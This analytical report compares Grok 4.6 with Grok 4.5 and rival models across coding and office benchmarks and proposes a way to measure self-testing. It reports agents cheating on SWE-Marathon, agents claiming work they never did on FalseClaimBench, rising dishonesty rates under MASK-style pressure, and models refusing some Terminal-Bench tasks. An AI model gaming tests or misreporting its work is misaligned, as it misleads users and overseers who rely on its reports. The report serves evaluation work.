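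Models tend to succeed and fail on the same DeepSWE tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* analyzes 36,289 individual results using a formula that predicts success from a model's ability and a task's difficulty. On results held back from the analysis, the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 84.5% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in ability between the models, but it also suggests that many of the same tasks are difficult for them.

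Datacurve published run-to-run confidence intervals for eight other models in June, ranging from ±1 to ±6 points. If each Grok had the widest of these, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±8.5 points, which is less than the gain. In later measurements, Grok 4.6 scored 65.2% instead of 65.9% (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*), and Grok 4.5 scored 53% instead of 54% (SpaceXAI's July card). The gain is between 11.2 and 12.9 points, depending on which scores are used.

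The published information doesn't allow the same calculation for CursorBench and APEX-SWE. If each model attempted each task once and the results weren't paired by task, a 3.2-point gain on CursorBench would need about 1,600 tasks to be statistically significant, and a 2.8-point gain on APEX-SWE would need about 2,400. With paired results, about 400 and 525 tasks, respectively, would be enough if the two Groks' results differed only as often as GPT-5.2's did between attempts. Cursor warns that small differences on its leaderboard may not be statistically meaningful.

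The four gains are more convincing together than separately. If the models were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, Grok 4.6 would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. However, SpaceXAI chose which results to publish. Its card for Grok 4.5 also included two other tests of repository work, SWE-Bench Pro (64.7%) and SWE-Bench Multilingual (78.0%), and its card for Grok 4.6 omits both. SpaceXAI may have dropped them because harder tests had become available, but their absence makes the four gains weaker evidence of improvement.

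### Rivals in August 2026

At high effort, Grok 4.6 came a close third on FrontierCode, APEX-SWE and CursorBench, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. It was further behind on DeepSWE, where it came sixth with 65.9%, after Claude Opus 5 (74%), GPT-5.6 Sol (73%), Claude Fable 5 (70%), Kimi K3 (69%) and GPT-5.5 (67%). The Claude models ran at their maximum effort. At extra-high effort, Grok 4.6 came first on CursorBench with 70.8%. SpaceXAI's launch table omits Claude Opus 5, which the model card shows ahead of Grok 4.6 on DeepSWE, FrontierCode and APEX-SWE.

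### Independent tests

Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tested 12 models shortly after Grok 4.6 came out. Grok 4.6 passed 83% of its runs and came fifth. Claude Opus 5 led with 92%, followed by Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 at 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 84%. Each model had about 63 runs, so the one-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a single run. The project didn't test Grok 4.5, so the results don't measure Grok 4.6's improvement over it.

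Grok 4.6 also did well on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 Python issues. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranked it fourth on 1 September with 95.6%, seven issues behind Claude Opus 5 at 97%. In the same harness, mini-swe-agent, Grok 4.6 solved only about two-thirds of DeepSWE, so the older benchmark is now too easy to separate the strongest models.

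## Scores on the longest tasks

Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on every long-task benchmark for which SpaceXAI published both scores. It improved clearly on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and on long office projects, but its 2.5-point gain on SWE-Marathon, which has the longest coding tasks, could easily be luck.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Building whole programs | 29.4% | 31.9% | +2.5 points |
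| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% | +10.3 points |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 47.1% | 57.5% | +10.4 points |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 1313 | 1577 | +264 Elo |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional documents | 1526 | 1753 | +227 Elo |

SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.6 as a model with a particular focus on long-running agents, but left SWE-Marathon out of the announcement's score table. The result appears only in the model card. The card has no Grok 4.6 score for FrontierSWE, which gives agents up to 20 hours per task. Grok 4.5 came second on FrontierSWE in July, behind Claude Fable 5.

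### Building whole programs in SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, and most of them ask an agent to build or rebuild an entire program. In one, the agent writes a compiler for the C programming language, and the grader compares it with the standard compiler gcc on 896 tests. In another, it builds a copy of the workplace chat service Slack. The grader runs 143 automated tests on the copy, and then a second AI agent clicks through it to judge the design and ease of use. The score is the lower of the two results, so a copy that passes every automated test can still score poorly because of a broken screen.

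*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. The agent gets between 2 and 10 hours and is not told the limit. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. The model writes only about 0.5% of them, and most of the rest is text that the harness resends.

Most tasks come with some visible tests that the agent can run any number of times, while stricter hidden tests determine the result. The benchmark's developers had an AI agent look for ways to pass each task without doing the work, and fixed the loopholes it found. Six tasks run without internet access so that agents can't download a solution.

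These defenses matter because agents do try to cheat. Desai and colleagues examined 1,300 attempts by 13 combinations of model and harness, none of which included Grok. In 132 attempts, the agent submitted work containing a clear cheat, and the defenses caught all of them. The researchers could only count cheats that left a trace.

Honest attempts mostly failed because the code didn't work or the agent ran out of time. Some agents got stuck, and one made 877 identical tool calls in a row. Using more tokens didn't help much. Among attempts at the same task, the 20% that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3% of the time.

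### How Grok 4.5 lost its lead

In July, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 scored highest of the models it compared on SWE-Marathon. In the August card, which uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, Grok 4.6 ranks sixth of eight models and Grok 4.5 ranks last. Grok 4.5's score hardly changed between the two reports, but the Claude models' scores nearly doubled.

| Model and effort | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change in points |
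|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 29.0% | 29.4% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 26.0% | 48.8% | +22.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 24.0% | 45.0% | +21.0 |

Grok 4.5's small lead in July could have been luck. The July scores are all whole percentages, which fits five attempts at each of the 20 tasks. That would mean Grok 4.5 succeeded only three more times than Claude Opus 4.8 in 100 attempts. But luck can't explain a rise of more than 20 points for both Claude models.

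SpaceXAI doesn't say what changed in version 1.1, and Abundant AI, which runs the benchmark, doesn't appear to have published a list of changes. Abundant AI was still working on the new version at the end of July, according to Daniel Vaughan (2026). He reported a score of 42.0% for Kimi K3 at that time. Its score in the August card is 48.1%, a much smaller rise than Claude's.

One possible explanation is that the new version fixed technical faults. The original study examined 746 failed attempts, 141 of which had crashed before the agent took its first step. If similar crashes mostly affected Claude, fixing them would have raised its scores and left Grok's largely unchanged. But crashes would need to have ruined nearly half of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to explain its whole gain, so they are unlikely to be the only cause.

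Longer time limits are another possible explanation. The Claude models ran at their maximum effort and Grok 4.5 at high effort, so Claude may have run out of time more often under the old limits. Abundant AI may also have replaced or revised some of the tasks, but all of these explanations are guesses.

The scores were inconsistent even before version 1.1. GPT-5.5 scored 12% in SpaceXAI's July card, but Vaughan lists it at about 26% in OpenAI's own harness. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Mercor (2026) published results for SWE-Marathon-Ext, a related set of 12 tasks in which models build copies of products such as Google Docs and Shopify. Grok 4.5 averaged 67% there and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 65%, so Claude does not have the large lead it has on version 1.1.

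Only the version 1.1 scores are useful for comparing the two Groks. Abundant AI ran both models on that version, so whatever changed should have affected both. Comparing Grok 4.6's 31.9% with the 29% from July would give nearly the same gain, but only by coincidence.

### Hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. They cover software, machine learning, science, security, system operations, hardware and media. The agent might have to produce a repaired database, a chip design, a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or a musical score.

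Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* lists 35 criteria that every task in the benchmark had to meet. The benchmark also went through a review in which AI agents tried to cheat, as SWE-Marathon did. The grader runs in a separate environment and receives only the work the agent submits, as in DeepSWE.

Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access but instructs them not to search for solutions to the specific task, an instruction its organizers call "surprisingly effective". Unlike SWE-Marathon, it also tells agents how much time they have.

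The previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, had become too easy to separate the best models. Grok 4.5 scored 83.3% on it in SpaceXAI's July card, one point behind Claude Fable 5. On version 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored 15.7% and Fable 5 scored 34.1%. Grok 4.6 scored 26.0%, closing more than half of that gap. Grok 4.6 also scored 88.4% on version 2.1 when Artificial Analysis tested it, but there was little room left to improve on that version.

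The harness could account for a little of the gain on version 3.0. Terminal-Bench had earlier measured Grok 4.5 at 17.8% in Cursor's command-line tool, about two points above its score in SpaceXAI's table. Grok 4.6 still scored 8.2 points more than that higher figure.

### Why the two coding gains differ

SpaceXAI doesn't explain why Grok 4.6 improved so much more on one of these benchmarks than on the other. The simplest explanation is chance. All eight scores in its SWE-Marathon table match whole numbers of successes out of 160 attempts, which would fit eight attempts at each of 20 tasks. If so, Grok 4.5 succeeded 47 times and Grok 4.6 succeeded 51 times.

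If the attempts were independent, the 2.5-point gain would have a standard error of about 5.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. If half of the variation came from differences in task difficulty, which affect both models alike, the interval would still range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 10. Grok 4.6 may therefore have improved on SWE-Marathon by nearly as much as on Terminal-Bench, or it may not have improved at all.

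The 10.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench is much less likely to be due to chance. Terminal-Bench usually involves five attempts at each task, or about 370 attempts per model. With that many attempts, the standard error is at most 3 points, less than a third of the gain.

The benchmarks start from different scores, so percentage points are a poor guide to how large a gain on SWE-Marathon would have been in line with the other results. A rough comparison assumes that faults occur independently and that a single fault makes an attempt fail. If an attempt contains m faults on average, the chance that it contains none is e^(−m), so a score s implies m = −ln(s).

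| Benchmark | Implied faults per attempt, Grok 4.5 | Implied faults per attempt, Grok 4.6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 7% |

If Grok 4.6 had cut its faults on SWE-Marathon by 27% too, it would have scored about 41%. That score is just inside the wider confidence interval and just outside the narrower one. So the low score probably isn't due to luck alone, but the evidence for a real weakness is limited.

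The statistical model behind this table is crude because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. With only 20 tasks, there may be very few that a small improvement could affect. If both Groks always solve five tasks and never solve another twelve, any difference in their scores has to come from the remaining three, and a better model can score almost the same as its predecessor. This is less likely on Terminal-Bench, which has nearly four times as many tasks.

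Differences in subject matter might also help explain the scores. SpaceXAI added technical and engineering material to Grok 4.6's training, which could help with the chip designs and scientific problems in Terminal-Bench. But it also trained the model on web development and kernel optimization, and SWE-Marathon has tasks of both kinds. So subject matter would explain the high Terminal-Bench score better than the low SWE-Marathon score.

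Grok 4.6 may have improved on tasks lasting an hour or two but not on much longer ones, which would be the least flattering possibility for SpaceXAI. Desai and colleagues report a median of 2,347 steps for SWE-Marathon and 824 for an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Errors build up over a long run, so a model needs to get much better at catching them before its score on the longest tasks rises.

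Better checking should help a lot on SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues studied 526 failures that they attributed to the agent and found some failure of validation in the records of all but two. They concluded that better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted its work. If Grok 4.6 had become much better at testing its own work on long tasks, its score here would probably have risen more.

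### Long office projects

Grok 4.6 made some of its largest gains on office work. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives an agent the files from a business project that would take people several weeks. The agent has no internet access and must produce documents such as financial models, presentations and memos. GDPval-AA v2, from the same company, tests how well models produce professional documents from a wide range of occupations.

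Both benchmarks report scores in **Elo**, a rating system from chess. Graders compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one, and each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which models. AA-Briefcase uses these comparisons for analysis and presentation, and combines them with a checklist on which Artificial Analysis marks whether the model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions.

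Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by 264 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and by 227 on GDPval-AA. In the usual form of Elo, those leads give Grok 4.6 expected win rates of 82% and 79%, respectively. The formula for the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the difference in ratings.

The conversion assumes that Artificial Analysis uses the standard chess scale, in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, so that two models' results against other models predict how they would do against each other. This second assumption can fail if, for example, one model wins mainly on presentation and another on analysis. The checklist also complicates the conversion, because passing an item isn't the same as beating a rival.

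Grok 4.6's 82% win rate measures how often its work was judged better than Grok 4.5's, not how often it completed a project correctly. If its reports were almost always better but only slightly, it would win most comparisons even if a client would have accepted both models' reports. Elo is also based on wins, which is partly why the Elo gains look larger than the coding gains.

Elo ratings also change when new models join the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.5 a GDPval-AA rating of 1543 at launch, and by August the same model's rating had fallen to 1526. A gap between two models' ratings is only meaningful if both ratings come from the same list, as they do here.

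APEX-Agents avoids these problems by grading each task pass or fail. Mercor sets long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and an agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Grok 4.5 scored 47.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 57.5%. That is a 26% reduction in faults by the rough measure above, close to the result for Terminal-Bench. The improvement in office work is therefore real and not just a product of the Elo scale.

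Grok 4.6 also ranks higher against its rivals in office work than in coding. In SpaceXAI's card, it comes second on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, effectively tied with Claude Fable 5 on both, and third on APEX-Agents. On the coding benchmarks, it comes fourth on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and sixth on SWE-Marathon.

However, "long" tasks differ greatly in how many steps they take. Grok 4.6 needs only about 53 model calls for an AA-Briefcase project that would take people weeks. A typical SWE-Marathon attempt takes many times more steps, although the two benchmarks may count steps differently. Success on AA-Briefcase shows that a model can handle a large and complicated assignment, but it is weak evidence that the model can keep a program working through thousands of steps.

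### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Grok 4.7

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released later in August, also compared the two Groks at the same effort setting. The organizers removed eight tasks, revised about 20 others and gave agents eight hours for every task. According to Terminal-Bench, the leading models now rarely run out of time.

Both Groks scored lower on the new version, while several rivals scored higher.

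| Model and effort | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 34.1% | 44.5% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 34.6% | 37.3% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 15.7% | 12.4% | −3.3 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 26.0% | 20.3% | −5.7 |

A new version of SWE-Marathon similarly helped Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Grok. The similarity makes longer time limits a more plausible explanation for the SWE-Marathon results, but far from a certain one. The latest models had refused to do two of the eight tasks, and removing those would raise the score of any model that had refused. Two others were so easy that the latest models always solved them, and removing those would lower every model's score.

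On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Grok 4.6 still beat Grok 4.5 by 7.9 points, so its gain on the earlier version of the benchmark wasn't specific to that version's tasks. *Terminal-Bench 4.0* also gives the tokens and cost of each full run, including one for Grok 4.7. The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, which makes it possible to estimate the cost per success.

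| Measure | Grok 4.5, high | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.7, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.4% | 20.3% | 37.6% |
| Total tokens | 3.4 billion | 4.0 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Total cost | $2,100 | $3,600 | $3,700 |
| Estimated cost per success | $51 | $54 | $30 |

Grok 4.6 succeeded about 63% more often than Grok 4.5. It also used about 18% more tokens at the same effort setting, so some of the gain may come from doing more work on each task. Its cost rose by much more than 18%, probably because its price for cached input is higher.

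Grok 4.7 then improved much more, from 20.3% to 37.6%. According to Cursor, it has a larger base model than Grok 4.6, and its reinforcement learning ran longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. Before the release, Musk said the model would have 2.1 trillion parameters, The Standard reported in *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Grok 4.6 has about 1.5 trillion.

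The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Grok 4.7 ran at extra-high effort and Grok 4.6 at high. On the circuit-design benchmark EEBench, extra-high effort raised Grok 4.6's score by seven points. The same gain here would still leave it about ten points behind Grok 4.7.

Grok 4.7 improved less on shorter tasks. On DeepSWE, with both models at high effort, it scored 71.0% against 65.2% for Grok 4.6. By the rough measure used earlier, that is a 20% reduction in faults, compared with 39% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Part of the difference must come from the higher effort setting, but one would expect this pattern if training on many-hour problems mainly helps with long tasks.

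Scores on the office benchmarks also rose. On a revised version of AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.7 scored 1657 and Grok 4.6 scored 1546, which gives Grok 4.7 an expected win rate of 65%. On GDPval they scored 1695 and 1605, which gives it an expected win rate of 63%. Grok 4.6 had a GDPval rating of 1753 in August, and its rating is lower now presumably because Artificial Analysis changed the scale. Its current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets one reference model at 1600 and rates the others against it. Grok 4.7 again ran at extra-high effort in both comparisons.

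These results suggest that Grok 4.6 was held back on long tasks by the size of its base model, too little practice on very long problems, or both. SpaceXAI changed the two together, so the scores can't separate their effects. Changing only the later training, as it apparently did between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, brought solid gains on many tasks but left a lot of room for improvement on the hardest ones. Grok 4.7 still trails the leaders on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. Cursor's launch table for Grok 4.7 has no score for SWE-Marathon, where Grok 4.6 had barely improved, so it doesn't show whether the new training helped there too.

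## Evidence on whether Grok 4.6 tests its work more

SpaceXAI did not report how often Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.5 tests its own work, either in its announcement or in the two model cards. The evidence on its claim that Grok 4.6 tests its work more is therefore indirect. It consists of one detailed example, a few scores that better checking could have raised, and some results that count against the claim. The claim may well be true, but most of this evidence would look much the same if it were false.

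### 297 attempts to speed up Grok

In its best example, SpaceXAI asked an early checkpoint of Grok 4.6 (a version saved before the final one) to speed up the company's own chat inference software, which computes Grok's replies. The model could experiment freely, but it had to verify that a change made the whole system faster before opening a pull request.

In five hours, the agent worked through 297 possible optimizations to the mixture-of-experts layers, attention (where the model relates each token to the others), kernel scheduling and communication between chips. It discarded every change that didn't measurably improve the whole system, including several that had passed microbenchmarks, which time one small piece of code alone. It then opened seven pull requests. Three of those changes are now used to serve live chat traffic. Together they increased throughput by 1.5% in decode, the stage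 that writes the reply, and by 3.1% in prefill, the stage that processes the prompt.

The discarded changes are the most impressive part, because a microbenchmark can be very misleading. If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the total time falls to 1 − f + f/k of what it was. For example, if a kernel takes 4% of the time and becomes 1.25 times as fast, the total falls to 0.96 + 0.04/1.25 = 0.992, a saving of only 0.8%. Even that saving disappears if the system was waiting for something else while the kernel ran.

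Gains this small are also hard to tell from noise. If the measured speed varies by about 1% from run to run, the agent would have to time the old and new versions about 32 times each to detect a 0.5% gain by the usual standard of two standard errors. Even then, about 2.3% of useless changes, or about seven out of 297, would pass by luck.

The agent's seven pull requests don't by themselves prove that it tested carefully. The three changes that SpaceXAI adopted are better evidence, since it reports a gain. SpaceXAI doesn't say what happened to the other four, how often the agent timed each change, or whether it retested the promising ones. The agent went through almost exactly one candidate per minute, so it probably tested many in parallel or dropped most after a quick trial.

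This run shows that Grok 4.6 can test a result properly and give up an idea that fails. But SpaceXAI had told it to verify its work, and the claim in the announcement is about a habit, which matters when the user says nothing about testing. If a user tells an agent to try the median function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 before finishing, even an agent that rarely tests anything will probably find the bug. A model's habits can differ a lot from its abilities. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely created new test files in the records that Chen and colleagues studied, though it can certainly write them.

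The example also has no baseline, because SpaceXAI reports no similar run in its card for Grok 4.5. The older model might have done equally well with the same instruction. The company doesn't say how many runs it tried before choosing this one, or which harness it used. If the agent ran in Grok Build's /goal mode, the separate verifier could have done some of the checking.

### Coding with and without verification

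Two of SpaceXAI's internal benchmarks allow a rough comparison, because agents could check their work in one and apparently not in the other. Both involve the low-level code that runs AI models on graphics chips.

InferenceEval asks an agent to make real changes to the software that serves Grok. Some tasks add a missing kernel, some fix scheduling errors, and others change how the system stores numbers without changing a single bit of the output. SpaceXAI wrote that it chose to "intentionally exclude verification of results from the loop" to measure skill at this kind of work more fairly. It doesn't say exactly what it blocked. Presumably the agent can read and edit the code but can't run it on a GPU to test it.

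In KernelBenchInternal, the agent receives a small model written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and has to replace parts of it with faster custom code (a kernel). It works in an isolated environment with a graphics chip and the usual coding tools, so it can compile its kernel, compare the output with the original, time it and try again. The grader runs the same checks and scores the kernel on both correctness and speed.

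Grok 4.6 improved on both benchmarks:

| Model and effort | InferenceEval, no verification | KernelBenchInternal, tools available |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.5, high | 41.3% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 44.1% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K3, max | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 38.9% | 34.0% |

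If the agent couldn't run tests on InferenceEval, the 5.6-point gain there can't come from running more of them. In that case, Grok 4.6 must have become better at writing this kind of code correctly without feedback. It could still reread its patch or work through an example in its reasoning, but those are weaker checks than running tests.

On KernelBenchInternal, the gain was 7.5 points. Subtracting the gain on InferenceEval leaves 1.9 points that better self-testing might explain. That figure means little, because the result depends on how one measures improvement. As a share of the points that Grok 4.5 missed, the two gains are nearly equal, at 10% on InferenceEval and 11% on KernelBenchInternal. Relative to the spread of rival models' scores, the InferenceEval gain is the larger of the two. The five rivals' scores span 5.2 points on InferenceEval, which is less than Grok 4.6's gain there,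 and 14.1 points on KernelBenchInternal, which is about twice its gain.

InferenceEval has agents change a large existing system, while KernelBenchInternal tasks start from a short, self-contained reference. Speed counts toward the KernelBenchInternal score, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 in environments built for kernel optimization. That training could have raised the KernelBenchInternal score more than the InferenceEval score, even if the model's testing habits hadn't changed. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of tasks in either benchmark, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is luck.

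The rankings are slight evidence against the claim that Grok 4.6 tests its work more. Of the seven models, Grok 4.6 ranked first when agents couldn't verify their results and fourth when they could run and time their code. Grok 4.5 fell from fourth to last.

One possible reason is that the Grok models use feedback less. Another is that InferenceEval uses SpaceXAI's own software, which may resemble code in the Grok models' training data. A third is that the Claude models and Kimi K3 ran at maximum effort, which may help more when there is something to test. Grok 4.6 gained three places on both benchmarks, so the rankings provide no evidence that its use of feedback improved more than its coding in general.

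### Security reviews and tests for maintainers

On SecureCodeReview, another internal benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 58.7% and Grok 4.5 scored 49.4%. The agent has to fix the security problems in a realistic codebase without adding new ones. For example, it might stop a login form from passing a user's text straight to the database, but log the user's password while debugging the fix. It could catch the second problem by reviewing its patch before submitting it.

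Self-review could therefore explain some of the 9.3-point gain, but so could knowing more about security. SpaceXAI's card has some evidence that Grok 4.6 does know more. Its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hacking that involve no patch to check, was 90.1%, up from 83.2% for Grok 4.5. SecureCodeReview also combines old security problems fixed and new ones avoided into one score. If SpaceXAI published them separately, a fall in new problems would be somewhat better evidence of self-review than a rise in old ones fixed.

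FrontierCode, on which Grok 4.6 gained 4.7 points, is more relevant because its grader examines the tests that an agent includes in its pull request. SpaceXAI names test coverage as one reason for using the benchmark. However, these tests are part of the submitted work, and an agent can write them without running them. An agent can also check its code thoroughly with temporary scripts that it deletes before submitting, which the grader doesn't examine.

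Even so, the individual results would show whether Grok 4.6 writes better tests, which SpaceXAI's overall score doesn't show. Cognition presumably knows how often each model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the repaired version.

### False claims, lies and made-up facts

SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench tests for a closely related problem, agents reporting work they never did. The grader compares an agent's claims with the final state of its workspace and calculates the share that are fully true. In SpaceXAI's July card, Grok 4.5 scored 84%, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2.

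The missing score for Grok 4.6 in the August card could mean that the result was worse, that SpaceXAI didn't run the test, or that it simply left the result out. The omission isn't necessarily suspicious, because the company also dropped other tests from the card, including one of political and social bias and one of questions about a codebase. But FalseClaimBench was still hard enough to be useful, since Grok 4.5 scored 84%, meaning about one in six of its claims or reports was at least partly false.

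This gap matters especially for a model that supposedly tests its work more, because it will presumably also report more tests, and users need to know whether those reports are true. Even a good score would not settle that completely, because running a test often leaves no trace in the project's files. A grader that looks only at the final workspace could miss an agent's false claim that all tests passed, so it would also need the record of the commands the agent ran.

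Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on two related measures. SpaceXAI tests honesty with a dataset derived from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. Grok 4.5 gave dishonest answers 0.67% of the time, and Grok 4.6 1.90%. The rate of hallucination, in which a model states something unsupported or made up, rose from 0.98% to 1.7%, still half of Claude Opus 4.8's 3.4%.

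SpaceXAI doesn't say how many prompts it used for either test. With 1,000 prompts, the dishonesty rates would mean about 7 dishonest answers from Grok 4.5 and 19 from Grok 4.6, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 prompts, they would mean about 2 and 6, and chance could easily explain that difference.

Neither rate measures self-testing. The hallucination test grades a single answer to a factual question, so there is no code to run and no earlier work to check. The honesty test compares what a model says with what it believes. A coding agent that never tests its work can still be honest if it says so, and constant testing doesn't stop an agent from lying under pressure or believing a faulty test. The two results are a reason to read Grok 4.6's closing messages more carefully, but they don't show whether it tested its work before writing them.

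A biology test is a little closer to self-review. In the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the model has to find the most important mistake in a description of a laboratory procedure. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%. If the test has 108 questions, which would fit both scores, Grok 4.6 got eight fewer right, and that difference could be chance. Finding mistakes in someone else's laboratory procedure also differs a lot from testing one's own code, so this is very weak evidence that Grok 4.6 became worse at spotting errors.

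### What others observed, and the claim about Grok 4.7

GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, tested Grok 4.6 before offering it to customers. It reported strong results on coding tasks in the terminal, especially longer tasks that need sustained reasoning and many tool calls. This mildly supports SpaceXAI's description of Grok 4.6 as a model for long-running work. But GitHub gave no scores, didn't compare the model with Grok 4.5, and didn't say whether the model checked its work. GitHub also charges customers to use the model, so it had a reason to describe it favorably.

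Individual developers could notice a change in testing, and Cursor invited its users to share their first impressions. These impressions are hard to interpret because people often give a new model harder tasks, which lead to more testing, and because Grok Build's verifier got new instructions within days of the release. A developer's report would be much more useful if it included both models' trajectories on the same task.

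On 21 September, SpaceXAI announced that the next model, Grok 4.7, "checks its own work more carefully". Cursor wrote that Grok 4.7 verifies results more carefully than Grok 4.6. This is a stronger claim than the August one, which was only about the amount of checking and not its quality.

The later claim is plausible, given Grok 4.7's longer training on harder problems, but the only support for it on either launch page is scores for finished tasks. Cursor also reports that Grok 4.7 took an average of 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1 at extra-high effort, but doesn't say how many of those steps were checks. Cursor describes the Grok 4.7 model card as covering capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations, so it is unclear from that description whether SpaceXAI measured verification there.

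If the claim is true, Grok 4.6 had room to improve at checking its work, but that doesn't mean it had improved on Grok 4.5.

### How to measure self-testing

A direct test would give both models the same long tasks in the same version of one harness, at the same effort setting. The instructions wouldn't mention testing, and the tester would switch off any separate verifier. The tester would keep every trajectory and save a copy of the code after each edit. Wang and colleagues did something similar in FeatureArc, comparing agents' own tests with hidden tests at each stage.

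The tester would first count the checks, which could be any commands whose results depend on the changed code, such as a test, a build or a short script. Longer runs tend to contain more checks, so the fairest measure is the number of checks per 100 steps. The tester could also count how often an agent checks a piece of work before starting the next one, which is the behavior SpaceXAI described.

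More checks are useful only if they catch mistakes, so the tester would also run hidden tests on the saved copies of the code. If one copy fails a hidden test, and the agent's own check then leads it to a fix that passes the test, the agent has caught one of its own bugs.

Finally, the tester would compare the agent's closing message with the hidden test results and the trajectory. If the message reports that the task is complete but the code fails the hidden tests, the report is false, though it may be an honest mistake. If the message reports a test run that isn't in the trajectory, the agent made up that run.

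Here is how the results might look for 50 tasks with four attempts at each. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Invented result | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Average steps per run | 200 | 240 |
| Average checks per run | 20 | 30 |
| Checks per 100 steps | 10 | 12.5 |
| Bugs the agents introduced | 400 | 360 |
| Bugs they found and fixed | 120 (30%) | 126 (35%) |
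| Bugs left at the end | 280 | 234 |
| Runs that passed the hidden tests | 80 | 96 |
| Runs the agents called complete | 180 | 180 |
| False reports of completion | 100 (56%) | 84 (47%) |

In this example, Grok 4.6 runs 50% more checks per task, but its longer runs account for half of that increase. The rest probably reflects a real change in how often it checks its work. If the difference between the models typically varied by 6 checks per 100 steps from task to task, its standard error over 50 tasks would be 6/√50, or about 0.85. The observed difference of 2.5 checks per 100 steps is nearly three times as large.

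The example also shows why a better score isn't enough to prove better self-testing. Grok 4.6 leaves 46 fewer bugs, partly because it introduces fewer in the first place. If B is the number of bugs introduced and c is the share caught, the number left is B(1 − c). The reduction between an old and a new model is then (B₁ − B₂)(1 − c₁) + B₂(c₂ − c₁). The first part comes from writing better code and the second from catching more bugs:

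- Better code: (400 − 360) × 0.70 = 28 fewer bugs
- Better checking: 360 × (0.35 − 0.30) = 18 fewer bugs

Better checking therefore accounts for about 39% of the improvement. The total number of bugs caught rose only from 120 to 126, so that count alone would have hidden most of this effect.

The improvement in false reports is less certain. If the runs were independent, the nine-point drop would have a standard error of about five points, so it could be due to chance. The tester would need about 250 completed runs from each model, instead of 180, for a drop of that size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the number of runs needed could differ.

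Another problem is that the share of bugs caught could fall even if a model had become better at checking. A better coder makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining bugs may be harder to find. To avoid this, the tester could give both models the same half-finished project, with the same bugs and a history that presents the work as the model's own, and compare how many of the bugs each one notices.

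Two further versions of the experiment would separate a model's habit of checking its work from its ability to do so. In one, the tester would tell both models to verify their work, as SpaceXAI did in the 297-optimization run. If Grok 4.5 then checked its work as often and as well as Grok 4.6, users of the older model could get the same benefit by adding that instruction to their requests.

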